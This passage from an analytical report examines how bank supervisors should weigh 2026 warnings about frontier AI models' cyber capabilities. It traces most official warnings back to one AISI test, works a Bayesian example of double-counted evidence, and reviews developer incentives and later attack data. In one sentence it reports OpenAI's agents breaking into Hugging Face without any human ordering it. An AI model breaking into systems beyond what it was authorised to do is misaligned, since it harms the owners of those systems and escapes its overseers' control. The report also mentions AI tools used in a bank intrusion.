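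The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) relies on AISI's simulated corporate network for evidence of how fast the models had improved. It says the models "are reported to be" highly capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws. In a footnote, the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited but calls the available evidence "broadly consistent and corroborative". Pieces of evidence corroborate each other only if they come from separate sources. The ESRB's description of AISI's test also omits that the network had no defenders.

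Aldasoro and colleagues are more open about their sources. They take their figures on the models' capabilities from AISI and cite Anthropic's technical post. But they report that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of AISI's expert-level tasks, whereas AISI first published 73%. A reader who saw both figures might think that two laboratories had tested the model.

The table lists seven official documents or statements from 2026 and the evidence their authors pointed to.

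| Who gave the warning | When | Evidence for what the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| British ministers | 15 April | AISI's test |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | 21 April | AISI's test |
| OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor | April | Stated as fact, with a link to AISI's test |
| A Singaporean minister | 5 May | Unnamed published evaluations, threat intelligence and contacts with AI labs |
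| Japan's Financial Services Agency | 22 May | AISI's finding about well-defended systems |
| ESRB | July | AISI's tests and reported abilities |
| Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS | July | AISI's tests and Anthropic's technical post |

Six of the seven trace back to AISI, and Singapore's unnamed evaluations may well have included AISI's test too. A supervisor who treats the seven as independent can become far too confident.

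Suppose a supervisor reads the announcement and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model poses a real danger to its banks. The supervisor then learns that the model has passed a test that a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 80 divided by 20, or 4.

Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and 16 of those would pass. Sixteen of the 80 harmless models would also pass. Half of the 32 models that pass would therefore be dangerous, so the supervisor's estimate should rise from 20% to 50%.

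In odds, a 20% chance is 1 to 4, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 1 to 1, or 50%. If the supervisor reads about the same test in five official reports and counts each as a new test, it multiplies the original odds by 4 five times, or by 1,024 in all. It then gets odds of 256 to 1, or over 99%, when the single test justifies only 50%.

With the three measures above, the miscounting would be expensive. At 50%, the probability the real evidence supports, the supervisor should start the emergency programme but not ban the remote-access software. At over 99%, it would also impose the ban. On the real evidence, the ban would prevent an average of $750 million in losses but cost $1.2 billion, for an average net loss to the country of $450 million.

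The advisory is worthwhile whatever the test result, because a failure would have lowered the supervisor's estimate to about 6%, still above the advisory's 2% threshold. The result matters most for measures of moderate cost, such as the emergency programme, which is worthwhile at an estimate of 50% but not at 20%.

A second test of the same strength would justify raising the estimate from 50% to 80% if different people ran it on different tasks, so that a mistake in one test would probably not affect the other. Before counting a warning as new evidence, a supervisor should trace it back to whoever ran the model. Kuran and Sunstein proposed an easily accessible scientific database to make people less dependent on popular perceptions of risk. The FSB could keep a similar database for frontier models, recording who ran each test, on which version, and with what limits.

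### What a developer gains and loses from alarm

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start a cascade to advance their own agenda. They may work in business, government, the media or charities, and their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. Public evidence does not establish whether Anthropic meant to cause alarm, but the company stood to gain from it in several ways.

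Anthropic got the attention of the world's finance ministers in a week when they had planned to discuss other things. It also attracted potential customers among banks that didn't have access to the model, and Japan's finance minister helped Japanese banks get it. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full attack run would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about five times as much as on other frontier models. Buyers will pay that much more only if they are convinced that the model is better.

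The company may also have gained influence over future rules. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic "a responsible company" and said in the same week that no adequate framework for governing such models existed. A developer with that reputation can expect governments to consult it when they write a framework. US officials were already considering working with AI companies, including Anthropic.

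Investors seem to have treated the announcement partly as a product launch. Shares in several cybersecurity firms fell sharply compared with the wider technology market. If investors had mainly expected more attacks, they would probably have bought these shares. Many commentators concluded that investors feared the new models would make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues also mention a more benign possibility, that companies would use the models to strengthen their own defences.

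Alarm also hurt Anthropic. It gave up nine weeks of public sales and offered its partners free usage, and the US export order in June took its two newest models offline. If a company persuades governments that its product is dangerous, they may regulate it as dangerous. Anthropic could not have known in April that this order would come, but more official scrutiny was an obvious risk.

OpenAI announced its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, during the week of the IMF meetings. OpenAI may have independently judged such models too dangerous for general release, or restricted access may have become a good way to advertise, and the announcement fits either explanation.

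These motives should make a supervisor more cautious, but they are not evidence that the claim is false. If Anthropic would have made the same announcement whether or not it was true, a supervisor should ignore it and keep its earlier estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. If the company was less likely to make a false claim because programmers would later check the bugs it described, the supervisor should raise that estimate somewhat.

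Later evidence broadly supports Anthropic's claim about how many flaws its models could find. It also supports the company's critics, because the model rated the flaws as more serious than they were.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Developers had warned about their own models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue any passage of text a user gave it. OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the research paper.

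Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the decision brought the model more press coverage than most technical papers get. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. On its own, that finding could have meant that the staged release had worked.

In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a model the same size as GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone who wanted to flood the internet with fake articles could have used it, but no such flood followed that autumn. OpenAI had probably exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 itself. Its more general concern was sounder, since later models did make convincing spam and fake articles cheap to produce.

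GPT-2 is only weak evidence about Mythos Preview. In 2019, OpenAI was predicting how people would use a text generator, whereas in 2026 Anthropic could point to specific flaws in widely used software, and programmers could check the ones that already had fixes. GPT-2 is better evidence of how long a developer's restrictions last. The students needed only six months to reproduce what OpenAI had withheld, so a supervisor should assume that such restrictions will protect banks for months rather than years.

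### What had happened by late 2026

The prediction of more patches came true. Aldasoro and colleagues counted critical entries (severity of at least 9 out of 10) in the US government's vulnerability database. They found about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Those seven weeks produced nearly 480 more critical flaws than they would have at the 2022 to 2025 rate. Monthly security fixes to Firefox rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement.

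Aldasoro and colleagues warn against attributing the whole rise to AI, because the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Their count also begins six days before Anthropic's announcement. Whatever the cause, banks' patching teams had more work to do.

The prediction of more attacks has less support so far. At the start of September, Martin reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. It was still early, since the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is good at writing exploits, only days before.

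A more worrying case came in October, when the security company CrowdStrike described an intrusion at South Korean banks. It thought the attacker was probably someone in China using two AI tools, Claude Code and an agent from a Chinese developer (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Claude Code is a programming tool that Anthropic sells to the public. If CrowdStrike is right, the attacker did not need a restricted model, and Anthropic's limits on Mythos could not have prevented the attack. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so it is also an interested party.

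In November, India's cyber agency warned of AI-driven attacks on financial firms, and Japan adopted emergency measures after a series of break-ins that its financial regulator did not attribute to AI. OpenAI's agents posed a different kind of danger when they broke into Hugging Face in July, because no criminal had ordered the break-in. None of these cases disrupted the whole financial system, which was the danger officials had discussed in Washington.

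Supervisors nevertheless became more demanding. According to Anand and colleagues, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether their defences used AI agents, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months, or by about April 2027.

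Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms' preparations and warned that frontier models might expose weaknesses in their arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*. In New York, a state regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful AI model could be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. The New York approach takes little effort and does not require the regulator to vouch for any developer's claim, but updating assessments after every launch would take up much of a bank's time.

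In the August letter, Bailey told financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption at several firms at once, and stressed the ability to restore systems from "bare metal", or rebuild them on empty machines. This is expensive, but it protects a bank against ordinary ransomware and faulty updates as well as AI. Under the cost-loss rule, a supervisor can therefore justify recommending it without being very sure about any one of these dangers.

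### Why few attacks prove little

The small number of confirmed attacks could mean either that the April warnings were a false alarm or that they worked. Banks that patched quickly and closed unused connections would have been harder to attack. If a quiet year was equally likely in both cases, it should not change a supervisor's estimate of how dangerous the models were.

Anthropic's restrictions may also have kept Mythos Preview out of criminals' hands, and some attacks may remain hidden. Aldasoro and colleagues note that breach data reveal more about the type of incident than about the tools used, partly because attackers do not report them.

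Comparing banks would provide better evidence. Suppose a supervisor finds that 2 of the 100 banks that patched fastest suffered a break-in, compared with 10 of the 100 slowest. That would suggest that the danger was real and that faster patching helped. Similar numbers in both groups would suggest that the urgency had achieved little. Slow banks are often badly run in other ways, so the supervisor would have to account for that, for example by comparing banks of similar size with similar security records before April.

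Records of failed attacks would help as well. Banks' logs should show intruders trying the newly patched flaws and failing if the warnings worked, but few such attempts if the alarm was false. Supervisors can ask the banks they license for these logs, patching dates and incident reports without the developer's help.
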